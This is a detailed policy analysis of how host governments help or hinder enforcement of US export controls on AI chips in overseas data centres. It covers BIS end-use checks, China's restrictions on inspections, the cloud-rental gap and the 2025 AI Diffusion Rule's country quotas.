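# How host governments help or hinder US export rules on AI chips in data centers abroad

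## Why US export rules depend on the country where the data center stands

US export controls on AI chips limit who outside the United States may buy, hold or use the most powerful processors for training and running artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods that also have military uses. China is the main target. In October 2022 BIS barred unlicensed sales of high-end AI chips to anyone operating in China, and it has revised the rules several times since.

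Many of the chips are in data centers in other countries, where US officials cannot enter a building, seize a server or order a company to open its books unless that country's government (the host government) agrees. Host governments want the investment that data centers bring, which can make them reluctant to police the companies that build and run the centers. How well the US rules work abroad therefore depends in good part on what host governments choose to do.

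### One chip's path to a renter in China

Suppose Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sells a batch to a US server maker such as Super Micro or Dell. The server maker builds the chips into servers, which it sells to a company that runs a data center in a third country. That company rents computing time on the servers to a customer headquartered in China.

BIS has clear authority while the goods are still in the United States, because both companies are American and subject to US law. When the servers leave, the exporter has to file the details of the shipment electronically, and BIS can read the filings, as Avellar and Grunewald explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). If the sale needs a license, the application also gives the quantity and the end user. BIS then knows what left the country, who bought it and what the buyer said it was for.

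After that it knows less. Many servers pass through a distributor and then a reseller before they reach a data center, and the resellers are many small firms around the world. Nvidia and the server maker are liable for what a reseller does only if they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert the chips to a place, person or use that the authorization does not allow. An exporter that sees warning signs must ask questions, and it cannot protect itself by declining to look. The reseller is liable too, but its records are kept abroad.

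Once servers are installed, the best evidence of their location is the operator's own inventory. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the EAR's ordinary recordkeeping rules do not require operators to keep one. The exception is Data Center Validated End Users, which are foreign data centers that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled chips without a license for each shipment. They must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. For all other data centers, BIS has its own files, which show how many chips went to a buyer over time but not how many are in the building today.

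The rental leaves the least evidence for US officials to find, because the Chinese customer uses the servers over a network and the servers stay where they are. The operator may be the only party that knows who the customer is, and until November 2026 operators had no general duty under the EAR to find out.

### What the law covers

The EAR still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines an export mainly as a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. The bureau's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. The operator in the example would be making a reexport if it trucked its servers over a border, and an in-country transfer if it sold them to a company across town.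 Either can require a US license even if no American takes part.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, covers "all U.S. origin items wherever located". It also covers some foreign-made goods, including those in which controlled US content exceeds a set share of the value, usually 25%. The foreign direct product rule adds certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. That rule matters a great deal for chips because chip factories almost everywhere use American machines. Whether a covered item needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use.

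US export law "follows the goods," according to the *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024), in which the Departments of Commerce, the Treasury, and Justice warn foreign companies about their exposure to US law. The note adds that many other countries control only direct exports. A host government may therefore find it unfamiliar for a US agency to assert authority over a sale between two local companies, in local currency, of equipment that arrived legally. Part 734 of the EAR also states that complying with US rules does not relieve a company of its obligations under foreign law, including the host's.

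To enforce the rules, BIS has to establish where the chips are, who is using them and what they are using them for. Avellar and Grunewald treat these as separate problems because each requires different evidence. Serial numbers in a server hall show where the chips are, and corporate filings can show who really owns a buyer. Use is harder to establish, and the best evidence is likely to be the operator's records of how much computing capacity each customer received. Even when a chip is in the declared rack, its user may be a company that could not lawfully have bought it.

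### Legal reach and physical reach

The United States can act against a foreign company in several ways without anyone's permission. BIS can impose civil fines. It can also put the company on the Entity List, which means that exports to the company need a license that BIS usually refuses. Or it can issue a denial order, which bars the company from sending or receiving anything subject to the EAR. In June 2023 BIS issued a temporary denial order against the Aratos Group, a network of defense companies in the Netherlands and Greece, for acting as a procurement network for Russian intelligence. In April 2023 the US and Singapore arms of Seagate, a maker of hard disk drives, agreed to pay a $300 million penalty over sales to the Chinese company Huawei.

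Such measures work best on companies that need continued access to American goods and markets, such as Seagate. A shell company set up for one purchase of servers does not need that access, and by the time BIS lists it, the servers may be in China and the owners may have registered a new name.

Other enforcement steps require someone in the host country. US prosecutors can indict a person abroad, but to try that person they generally need an arrest and extradition. Avellar and Grunewald make a similar point about evidence. They say that tracing chips through a foreign company requires access to its records and perhaps a visit to its premises, and that this may be impractical without formal cooperation between the two governments.

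A smuggling case from the Baltic states shows how governments can cooperate when their interests align. In October 2022 US prosecutors unsealed charges against four people and two companies over a plan to send a high-precision grinding machine through Latvia to Russia. US authorities intercepted the machine in Latvia, presumably with that country's consent. Two defendants pleaded guilty, and the United States later gave about $500,000 of the forfeited money to the Estonian government. Latvia and Estonia have urgent reasons of their own to keep such machines out of Russia, but a government that trades heavily with China and wants to attract data center investors has much less reason to help enforce US rules on chips.

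US officials usually inspect a foreign facility through an end-use check, a visit or inquiry to confirm that an item is where the buyer declared it would be and is being used as declared. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes how a check after shipment works. Specialists at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) review shipping records, licenses and intelligence to identify risky shipments. An export control officer then visits the buyer, and the specialist recommends one of three ratings: favorable, unfavorable, or "unverified" if the officer could not complete the check, for instance because the buyer would not cooperate or the officer could not enter the facility. After an unverified rating, BIS can put the buyer on a watch list or open an investigation, but it still does not know where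 the goods are. The host government may itself obstruct a check, as China's has.

Inspectors who are allowed into a data center can still be deceived. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men, including a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion worth of its servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald summarize it, the conspirators replaced servers that had already gone to China with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who only counted boxes and read labels would have found nothing wrong. To detect the replicas, an inspector needs time and permission to handle the equipment and test whether it runs.

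### BIS's officers and budget

The head of BIS told a House committee in July that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas, and asked for money to raise the number to 65 (Kessler, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). In mid-2025, BIS had fewer, with 12 export control officers abroad, and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), though the two counts may not cover quite the same jobs.

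The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before shipment. Officers stationed at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the checks, or some 1,600. If there were 12 such officers all year, each did about 135, more than one every two working days. The checks cover everything under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment, so AI chips are one item among many.

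BIS checks few exports even to the country that worries it most. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 174 checks after shipment for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, against nearly 1.8 million exports, or about one in 10,000. The larger figure includes all exports, not just sensitive ones, so the ratio somewhat understates how often BIS checks sensitive goods. The auditors also found failures that no host government had caused. Of 642 checks that BIS had approved for fiscal years 2020 to 2024, 99 were still open in its tracking system. In 23 of those cases nobody had done the check, and BIS's managers learned of it from the audit.

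BIS will probably get more money. It asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal 2027, up from $235 million the year before, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. Kessler said that the enforcement unit's share would rise from $122 million to $301 million and its positions from 299 to 669. The Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill would give BIS $414.2 million, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, but the bill was still a committee draft in mid-November 2026. BIS's funding had already roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, and GAO, Congress's audit agency, found in 2025 that BIS had no long-term plan for the staff it needs.

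Avellar and Grunewald expect that even the full $450 million would not be enough for BIS. The money would pay for more officers to request access to data centers abroad, but the host government would still decide whether they get it.

### Why renting escaped the rules

For nearly 18 years, BIS's reading of the law left computing rentals almost free of export controls. In October 2008, a company asked BIS how the EAR applied to cloud computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. If the user then sends the results of its computation abroad, the provider is not the exporter. Providers therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

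Under the opinion, a US provider still needed a license if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. Sending controlled software or manuals to the customer would also count as an export. An existing rule barred nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using certain exported computers, even remotely. BIS held that this rule did not apply when a cloud service spread work over many machines and nobody could tell which user was on which machine. That described cloud computing fairly well in 2009, but it fits badly when a customer reserves thousands of identifiable AI chips for months to train a model.

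The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that customers use online without downloading it. The customer sends in data and gets processed data back, so no software leaves the server.

As a result, an operator could lawfully offer a Chinese company remote use of chips that required a license to ship to China. A rule that BIS issued on November 16, 2026 "materially narrows" this gap, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Before then, a host government that wanted to help would usually have had no violation of US law to act on.

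### What a willing host can lawfully do

A host government's willingness to help is not enough if its own statutes give its officials nothing to enforce. Most US allies built their export control laws around multilateral agreements, mainly to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The broadest of these agreements, the Wassenaar Arrangement, adds items to its control list only by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block any addition. Additions can take up to three years, and the founding document rules out controls aimed at any one state. The US chip controls are largely outside this system.

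*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, compares US powers with those of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

| Type of control | United States | Allies in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of controlled goods | BIS can add items alone and aim them at one country | Can generally add items alone; no China-wide controls on advanced chips, except in part in Taiwan |
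| Named foreign buyers | Entity List, with many Chinese AI and chip companies | None in the EU outside sanctions law; narrower powers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Forbidden uses | Include making advanced chips in China | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses, with the EU a possible exception |
| Services by citizens and companies | Include support for advanced chipmaking in China | Weapons of mass destruction only |
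| Foreign-made goods abroad | Foreign direct product rule | No meaningful equivalent |

Such a government could therefore put AI chips on its own control list and stop them at the port. It would have much more trouble stopping a sale inside the country to a company that only the United States has blacklisted. Stopping someone from renting the chips to that company would be even harder, since nothing reaches the port.

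CSIS also found that law is only part of the explanation. When the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023, they used powers they already had; Japan's came from a 1949 act. Both announced their plans in March, but Japan's controls took effect in July and the Dutch controls in September. China imported $5 billion of such equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. The survey does not cover Malaysia, Singapore or the Gulf states, but their governments, too, may lack a power or have one and not use it.

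According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, recent US trade agreements with several countries oblige them to align with US export controls and coordinate on enforcement. A government that signs one may still have to pass a law before it can act against a company in its own country.

A host government can help in four main ways, which differ in how much they require of it. Permitting inspections requires the least, since the government need only admit US officials or other inspectors and tell the operator to cooperate. Inspections provide good evidence of where chips are, but they are of little use against rentals, because the rented chips are where they should be.

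Records shared by the host government can reveal more about who is behind a purchase. Customs entries, company registers and an operator's contracts can connect a local buyer to a Chinese parent company, or show that a data center bought far more servers than it has room for. The host needs legal authority to give these records to a foreign agency, and confidentiality rules may prevent it from doing so.

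Restricting customers means the host government tells operators whom they may sell or rent to, either by statute or as a condition of permits, land or power. This form of help affects renting most directly. It is also the one in which the host gives up the most, because it turns away paying customers and publicly sides against China.

A host government that prosecutes under its own law can use its police and courts, which have powers of search and arrest that BIS lacks abroad. But prosecutors need a domestic offense. Where breaking a US rule is not a crime, they have to charge something else, such as a false customs declaration or, as in Singapore, fraud on the company that supplied the servers.

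## China and the inspections that need the host's consent

Admitting inspectors is the least demanding way for a host government to help, but for long periods China has not done even that. The United States and China have argued over end-use checks since the late 1990s, and in 2022 BIS tried to compel China to allow them with a penalty and two deadlines. The dispute is the clearest test so far of what the United States can do when a host will not cooperate, but the checks cover exported goods in general. The parties in the published results are mostly manufacturers, universities and research institutes, and none appears to run an AI data center.

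### How a check in China works

US officials began regular checks in China after President Clinton's summit in Beijing in June 1998. By October 2000 they had completed 100, fewer than one a week, mostly on high-performance computers. Until 2004 the Chinese government limited the number and scope of checks after shipment, according to GAO's *Challenges with Commerce's Validated End-User Program* (2008).

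In April 2004 the US Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce agreed on an End-Use Visit Understanding. It sets procedures for the visits and for consulting when problems come up, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S., China Reach Agreement on Export Controls, Trade Promotion* (2004). The text of the understanding is classified, so outsiders know only the parts that appear in US regulations and audits.

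The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) requires exporters to obtain an End-User Statement from the Chinese ministry before shipping most goods that need a license and are worth more than $50,000. After shipment, BIS asks the ministry for a visit, which the ministry arranges with the company. Ministry officials attend while the US officer examines the goods, or the records of what became of them.

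At first the understanding worked well. Kenneth Juster, then head of BIS, told reporters in October 2004 that US teams were making their visits without "any resistance" and had found no diversion, according to *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). In a speech the same day, Juster said BIS could license exports more flexibly to countries that gave it access, but not to countries that refused. China could therefore hope for more American technology in return for allowing the visits.

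GAO counted 1,466 licenses for chipmaking equipment and materials for China in fiscal years 2002 to 2007. Of these, 903 carried a condition that Commerce check the goods after shipment, but GAO wrote that checks on such equipment "remain limited." Commerce did not allow GAO to publish how many checks had taken place.

A dispute in 2007 and 2008 bears more directly on data centers. In June 2007 BIS created the Validated End-User program, the forerunner of today's program for data centers. It let trusted Chinese companies receive certain goods without individual licenses, and in return the companies agreed to admit US officials for on-site reviews. That October, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that Chinese entities needed its permission to host foreign governments for interviews or investigations about export controls, so the companies could no longer provide the promised access on their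 own.

The ministry wanted the reviews to follow either the 2004 understanding or a new agreement, and it asked BIS not to approve more companies until the two sides agreed on terms. BIS tried to use the 2004 understanding as a stopgap and asked the first five companies to obtain End-User Statements, which the program did not require. The two governments then postponed the one review that BIS had requested. GAO recommended that Commerce suspend the program in China. Commerce disagreed because it said the 2004 understanding covered all such inspections.

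By the early 2020s, visits were hard to get and sometimes too short. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that the Chinese ministry had routinely "constrained" the checks and sometimes given US officials only half a day to complete one.

### The two deadlines of October 2022

BIS changed its approach on October 7, 2022, the day it also announced its first broad controls on AI chips for China. Matthew Axelrod, then the head of export enforcement, issued a memorandum on what BIS would do when a foreign government prevents a check. As Axelrod (2022) explained in *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery*, the policy has two steps, each with a period of 60 days:

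1. BIS requests a check. If 60 days pass without one, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. Once the company is listed, BIS stops processing license applications for it until it passes a check.
2. A second 60 days begin when the company goes on the Unverified List. If BIS still cannot complete a check, it starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

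For companies already on the Unverified List, the second period began on the day of the memorandum, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*.

The Unverified List is the milder penalty. Exporters can no longer use license exceptions for a listed company, and they must get a signed statement from it before shipping goods that need no license. The Entity List is far more severe, and a committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides by majority vote whom to add. The 120 days are therefore a minimum, after which BIS still has to persuade other agencies.

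A rule issued the same day supplied the legal basis. Under that rule, a company can pose a risk "through certain circumstances that may be outside of its own control" (quoted in Paul Hastings' *New U.S. Semiconductor Technology Controls Impose Strict Burdens*), including a host government's sustained lack of cooperation. BIS had usually treated a failed check as the company's fault. Many Chinese companies replied, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, that their government's policies had kept them from complying, but that answer no longer helps them under the new rule.

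BIS added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List that day and removed nine that had passed checks. Axelrod said the 31, together with 50 companies already on the list, could move to the Entity List as soon as December 6.

### What happened when the deadlines passed

Nikakhtar doubted that China would give way and predicted that more and more companies would go onto the Unverified List and then the Entity List. The first results for China did not match this prediction. On December 16, 2022, BIS removed 26 Chinese parties and one Pakistani company from the Unverified List after completing checks on them, according to the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022). The same rule moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because Russia's government had prevented checks on them for 60 days or more.

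The Shanghai unit of WuXi Biologics, a Chinese company that develops and makes drugs for other firms, was among the 26. BIS had listed it in February 2022, before the new policy existed. BIS added 33 Chinese parties that month, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 33 Chinese Entities Now on Unverified List*, and said it could not complete the checks satisfactorily for reasons outside the US government's control. It removed WuXi's unit ten months later, after a successful check.

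Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which makes chipmaking machines, also passed its check and came off the Unverified List the same day. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) immediately put it on the Entity List. BIS also put the memory chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies, one of the 31 parties added to the Unverified List in October, on the Entity List. BIS's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) states that neither Entity List addition was related to a prevented check.

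BIS did not apply the second deadline automatically. Axelrod had described 81 companies as at risk, and the December rules took at most 37 of them off the Unverified List: the 27 that passed, the nine Russian parties and Yangtze Memory. At least 44 were therefore still on the list after December 6, and BIS had moved no Chinese company to the Entity List because a check was prevented. Perhaps it was satisfied as long as China kept scheduling visits. In August 2023 it removed 27 more Chinese parties after successful checks, according to BIS's *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023).

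There is little public evidence about the years since then. The inspector general's count of checks for fiscal 2024 shows that BIS was still getting into some buildings, but it does not separate the mainland from Hong Kong or show how many requests China delayed or refused. It is hard to say whether access is better or worse in 2026 than in 2023.

### Whether the pressure worked

In August 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the policy had "led directly" to checks in China, after "lengthy scheduling delays" there before October 2022. The threat probably made a real difference, since 26 Chinese parties passed their checks within ten weeks of the policy's announcement, after delays that had kept some of them on the list for much longer.

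But the 53 successful checks are weak evidence of how often Chinese buyers divert goods. BIS is judging its own policy, and it published how many companies passed but not how many visits it had requested. Diplomacy may also have contributed to the August 2023 removals, which came a week before the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, visited Beijing. And because China schedules the visits, it could have put forward the companies with the least to hide.

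The policy penalizes companies for what their government does so that they will press the government to relent. This can work if the company needs American goods, its government cares about the loss, and passing a check restores access. In 2022, these conditions held for many Chinese organizations, including drug makers and universities that wanted ordinary US equipment. In 2026, by contrast, the US directly threatened host governments that tolerate violations.

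Russia did not allow inspections after the United States listed nine Russian companies. The United States and 37 other countries had already imposed sweeping export controls on Russia after it invaded Ukraine, so the companies had little more to lose and their government had little reason to admit US officials in wartime. The listings punished the companies and perhaps blocked some further purchases.

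The third condition is doubtful in China's most sensitive industries. Shanghai Micro Electronics passed its check but still lost access to American goods. BIS had grounds for listing the company, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that China gains nothing by letting inspectors into an advanced chip company. AI chips present the same problem because, under the October 2022 rules, US agencies review license applications for Chinese buyers with a presumption of denial. A promise of flexible licensing helped bring about the 2004 understanding, but the United States cannot easily repeat that promise for goods it does not intend to sell.

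### What a visit arranged by the host can prove

An officer who arrives on an agreed date can confirm that a machine is there that day. For large factory equipment, this is fairly good evidence of where it is kept, because moving it is slow and expensive. The visit is weaker evidence of how the equipment is used, because the company has had time to prepare and ministry officials are present when its staff answer questions. On a half-day visit, the officer may have to choose between seeing the goods and reading the records.

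BIS recognizes that passing a check has limited meaning. The Federal Register notice of December 2022 states that removing a company from the Unverified List does not prevent BIS from adding it to the Entity List later. A government's refusal to allow a check is also ambiguous, because the government may be hiding a diversion, protecting an unrelated secret or objecting on principle to foreign officials enforcing foreign law on its territory. That is why BIS treats a prevented check as a risk and does not have to show that the company did anything wrong.

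### Chinese laws against helping foreign enforcement

A Chinese company that wants to pass a check cannot arrange one with BIS on its own. Besides the ministry's announcement of October 2007, two laws from 2021 restrict it. The Data Security Law forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids organizations and individuals from carrying out, or helping to carry out, foreign measures that China considers discriminatory against its citizens and companies, and lets injured parties sue. A company can thus face a US penalty if no check takes place and a Chinese one if it arranges the check itself, a conflict that only the Chinese government can resolve by giving permission.

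In August 2026 China also acted against private bodies that gather evidence for US regulators. It imposed countermeasures on Compliance Testing, an Arizona company, for assisting the US telecommunications regulator, and on six other US entities for supporting sanctions related to Xinjiang, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out countermeasures against U.S. restrictive measures* (2026). It also suspended the authority of US-based certification bodies to carry out follow-up factory inspections under China's product certification system.

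In ChinaTechNews' *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026), the analysis firm Eurasia Group described Beijing's retaliatory measures as its first sanctions on firms that help enforce the US law against goods made with Uyghur forced labor, and saw "significant implications" for American businesses in China. The measures did not concern end-use checks, but they suggest that replacing US officials with private auditors would not by itself overcome a host's objections, because the host can penalize the auditors too.

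These laws could matter outside China. If a Chinese-owned operator runs a data center in Southeast Asia but stores its customer records in China, the Data Security Law could bar the operator from giving them to BIS, even if the host government had no objection.

### What carries over to data centers

The threat of a listing should work at least as well on an established data center operator as on a Chinese drug maker. To stay competitive, an operator has to keep buying new chips and spare parts, and nearly all of the best ones fall under US rules. A host government that has courted data center investment would not want a flagship project on the Entity List. Most governments also have less reason than China to object to the checks. Axelrod said that foreign governments generally welcome them because they want US exports.

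Two 60-day periods may be tolerable for checking whether a factory still has its machine, but they are too long for chips, because a crew can unplug servers and truck them away in days. If the host allows a visit in the fourth month, inspectors could find an empty hall, or servers brought in for the visit. Half a day would also be too short to test more than a sample in a building with thousands of servers.

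China's experience with end-use checks is least helpful for understanding rentals, because a data center that rents its chips to a Chinese company can still pass a check. To identify the renter, an officer would need customer contracts and usage records as well as access to the building.

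## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and larger quotas for cooperating countries

The 2022 policy on end-use checks put pressure on governments by threatening their companies. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS offered governments a reward instead. Its AI Diffusion Rule capped the advanced chips that most countries could buy, and it allowed BIS to double the cap for a government that gave the United States suitable promises. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply, so it shows what the United States was prepared to offer but not whether such an offer works.

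### Approving data centers one at a time

The rule built on a smaller program, Validated End-User, which had led to the 2007 dispute with China. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened that program to data centers in countries not under a US arms embargo. An approved data center does not need a license for each shipment of AI chips.

A committee of the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides on applications. According to BIS, it considers the level of the technology and the data center's customers and compliance plans. King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway* (2024) adds that the review covers physical security and cybersecurity. In January 2025 BIS asked applicants to disclose dealings, such as direct sales or contracts, with government and military bodies in arms-embargoed countries and Macau.

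One company may own a data center's building, another may own the chips, and a third may run them. BIS wants the chips' owner to apply. If another company operates the chips, both need approval, and the applicant may have to get written assurances from the other firms involved.

The operator writes the inventory logs and twice-yearly reports that BIS requires, so BIS needs another way to check whether they are true. Approved companies agree to on-site reviews by US officials for this purpose.

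The host government's role in the program was less defined. US agencies could consider its assurances about protecting the technology, but the program offered no fixed reward for giving them. The host could also undo the company's promises, as China did in 2007.

### A ceiling for each country

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. Earlier rules had covered only certain countries, along with companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. BIS explained that Chinese companies had reportedly bought chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries not subject to the controls, and that a worldwide requirement would also let it see where chips were going and who was using them.

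The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, kept nearly unrestricted access to the chips. BIS chose them because their governments already had measures against diversion and it expected their companies to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. A buyer from one of these countries mainly had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group without BIS's permission, and not to rent such companies enough computing power to train the most advanced closed models.

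BIS kept its presumption that it would deny licenses for China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries. The remaining countries, about 150, formed a middle group, and each had the same ceiling.

BIS set the ceiling in total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,975 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

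Each middle-group country could receive chips totaling 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count toward this ceiling. BIS would normally approve licenses until a country reached the ceiling and deny them afterwards. Because BIS measured the quota in computing power, a country could have bought only about 25,000 chips if each was twice as powerful as an H100.

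Three provisions let more chips in:

- **Government assurances.** BIS could raise a country's ceiling by up to 100%, to 1.58 billion TPP or about 100,000 chips, if its government gave the United States assurances about protecting them.
- **Small orders.** Any buyer outside the arms-embargoed countries could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. That equals about 1,700 H100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, and these chips did not count toward the country's ceiling.
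- **Approved operators.** BIS split the 2024 data center program in two. A company based in a middle-group country could become a National Validated End User, with its own allowance that rose each quarter and reached 5.064 billion TPP, or about 320,000 chips, in 2027. A company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could become a Universal Validated End User and build data centers in many countries under one approval.

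The small-order exception required the exporter to ship directly to the buyer, without a distributor. Companies with the same ultimate parent shared one allowance, and the buyer had to certify that it was still within the limit. The exporter also had to notify BIS before any shipment of about 200 chips or more.

Even so, BIS would have relied on buyers to disclose who owned them. Thirty shell companies with no visible connection could have ordered 51,000 chips in a year, more than a country's three-year quota. BIS could have noticed the pattern in the exporters' notices, but it would probably have needed the host country's company records to prove that one person controlled all thirty.

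### A campus of 120,000 GPUs

Suppose a company in a middle-group country wants to build a data center campus with 120,000 H100s. At 15,800 TPP each, the chips total 1.896 billion TPP. The table shows what the company could have received by each route if nobody else in the country bought chips under the national ceiling.

| Route | Limit in TPP | H100 equivalents | Share of the campus |
|---|---|---|---|
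| No agreement, through 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 42% |
| Government agreement with the full increase, through 2027 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 83% |
| Approved national operator, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 33% |
| Approved national operator, last quarter of 2025 | 1.5825 billion | 100,000 | 83% |
| Approved national operator, first quarter of 2026 | 1.899 billion | 120,000 | 100% |

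Without an agreement, the campus would get fewer than half its chips and leave none for any other large buyer in the country. The company could add about 5,000 chips by using the small-order exception in all three years. Even with an agreement and those extra chips, the campus would be about 15,000 short.

As an approved operator, the company could fill the campus by early 2026. Its chips would not count toward the national ceiling, and a second approved operator in the same country would have its own allowance. BIS set these allowances to keep each operator's cluster about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

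The country could also invite an American cloud company to build the campus. A company with Universal Validated End User status could place no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside the allied group, and no more than 25% in all such countries together. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. To put 120,000 H100s in one country outside the allied group, a company would need the equivalent of at least 1.7 million H100s worldwide, a condition few companies could have met in 2025.

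The example shows a weakness in what the rule offered governments. A government that signed would gain at most 50,000 chips for its whole country over three years. One approved operator could have more than six times as many in 2027, and a company could apply for approval whether or not its government had signed. A government that mainly wanted one very large campus therefore had more reason to help a local company through BIS's review than to negotiate an agreement.

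An agreement helped a country more if it had many mid-sized buyers, such as universities, banks and smaller cloud companies. These buyers might each want several thousand chips but be unable to afford the security measures and paperwork that BIS required of an approved operator.

### What a government had to promise

The rule described only in general terms what a government had to do to qualify for a larger quota. According to BIS, the government had to promise to protect the chips in line with US security interests. TecEx, a trade compliance company, described a broader promise to align the government's work on export controls, clean energy and technology security with that of the United States and to affirm shared values on AI.

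The Departments of State and Commerce were to lead the talks. A company that wanted to exceed its country's ceiling could help start them by naming in its license application the foreign officials BIS should contact. BIS would then add the country to a list in the regulations, which had no countries on it when BIS published the rule.

A government qualified for a larger quota once the United States decided that it had given appropriate assurances, even if it had not yet carried them out. The increase could be up to 100%, so BIS could have kept some leverage by granting less at first. It could also have taken a country off the list, but chips already delivered would have stayed in the country.

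Signing would have been much easier than doing what the promise implied. To protect chips after delivery, a government needs to know where they are and be able to act when someone moves them. It might have to require licenses for domestic resale, give its customs and police the power to search data centers, and let its officials share company records with BIS. In many countries that would take new legislation. CSIS found that even close US allies lack some of the powers they would need. Few middle-group governments are likely to have had broader ones. A government that signed in mid-2025 could have spent much of the period to 2027 passing such a law.

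BIS would also have needed the host's help to run the quotas accurately. It planned to count the computing power on the licenses it granted, using the purchase orders that applicants had to submit. But it said chips would stop counting toward the ceiling if they failed, were lost, or were relocated or resold, and purchase orders cannot show any of this. If an operator reported that 3,000 chips had failed and asked for replacements, BIS would have had to find out whether the old chips had really failed or were running in China.

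Even a perfect count of the chips in a country would not have shown who was renting them. The ceiling limited how many chips a country could have, and it was the same whether a data center served local hospitals or rented all its capacity to a company in China. A government could have kept every chip within its borders, as promised, without asking operators who their customers were.

### The arguments for and against

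BIS defended the quotas mainly as predictable, since companies would know for three years how much they could buy. The low default ceiling would also encourage data centers to accept security measures in return for more chips. The formula had a diplomatic advantage too, because any government could calculate what an agreement was worth before opening talks and would know that its neighbors had the same offer. The United States would not have to bargain over chip numbers with each country, which the Trump administration later did with Gulf states.

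The offer was also flawed because it set the same quota, 50,000 chips, for Malta and India. That was far more than Malta was likely to need and very little for a country of 1.4 billion people. Malta would have had almost no reason to give assurances in return for a larger quota, while India could have found even the doubled quota too small to be worth new obligations.

Many partners resented being in the middle group. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a CSIS analysis (Harithas, 2025), compared the allies to first-class train passengers and described the middle group as "stuck in coach". The allied list included only ten of the 27 EU members. Poland, Portugal and Greece were NATO allies, but they had the same ceiling as countries with no US alliance. The European Commission objected publicly in January 2025. BIS was asking these governments to do new enforcement work just after telling them that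 it trusted them less than their neighbors.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in February 2025 that middle-group countries would turn to China for AI infrastructure if they could not rely on American supply. A country that switched would also have less to lose by ignoring US export rules. BIS thought there were few alternatives, since it had found that many foreign developers of advanced models depended on chips made with US technology. That was probably right for the largest training clusters in early 2025, but it was less reassuring over a longer period, because a customer that expects to reach its quota has a reason to try other suppliers early.

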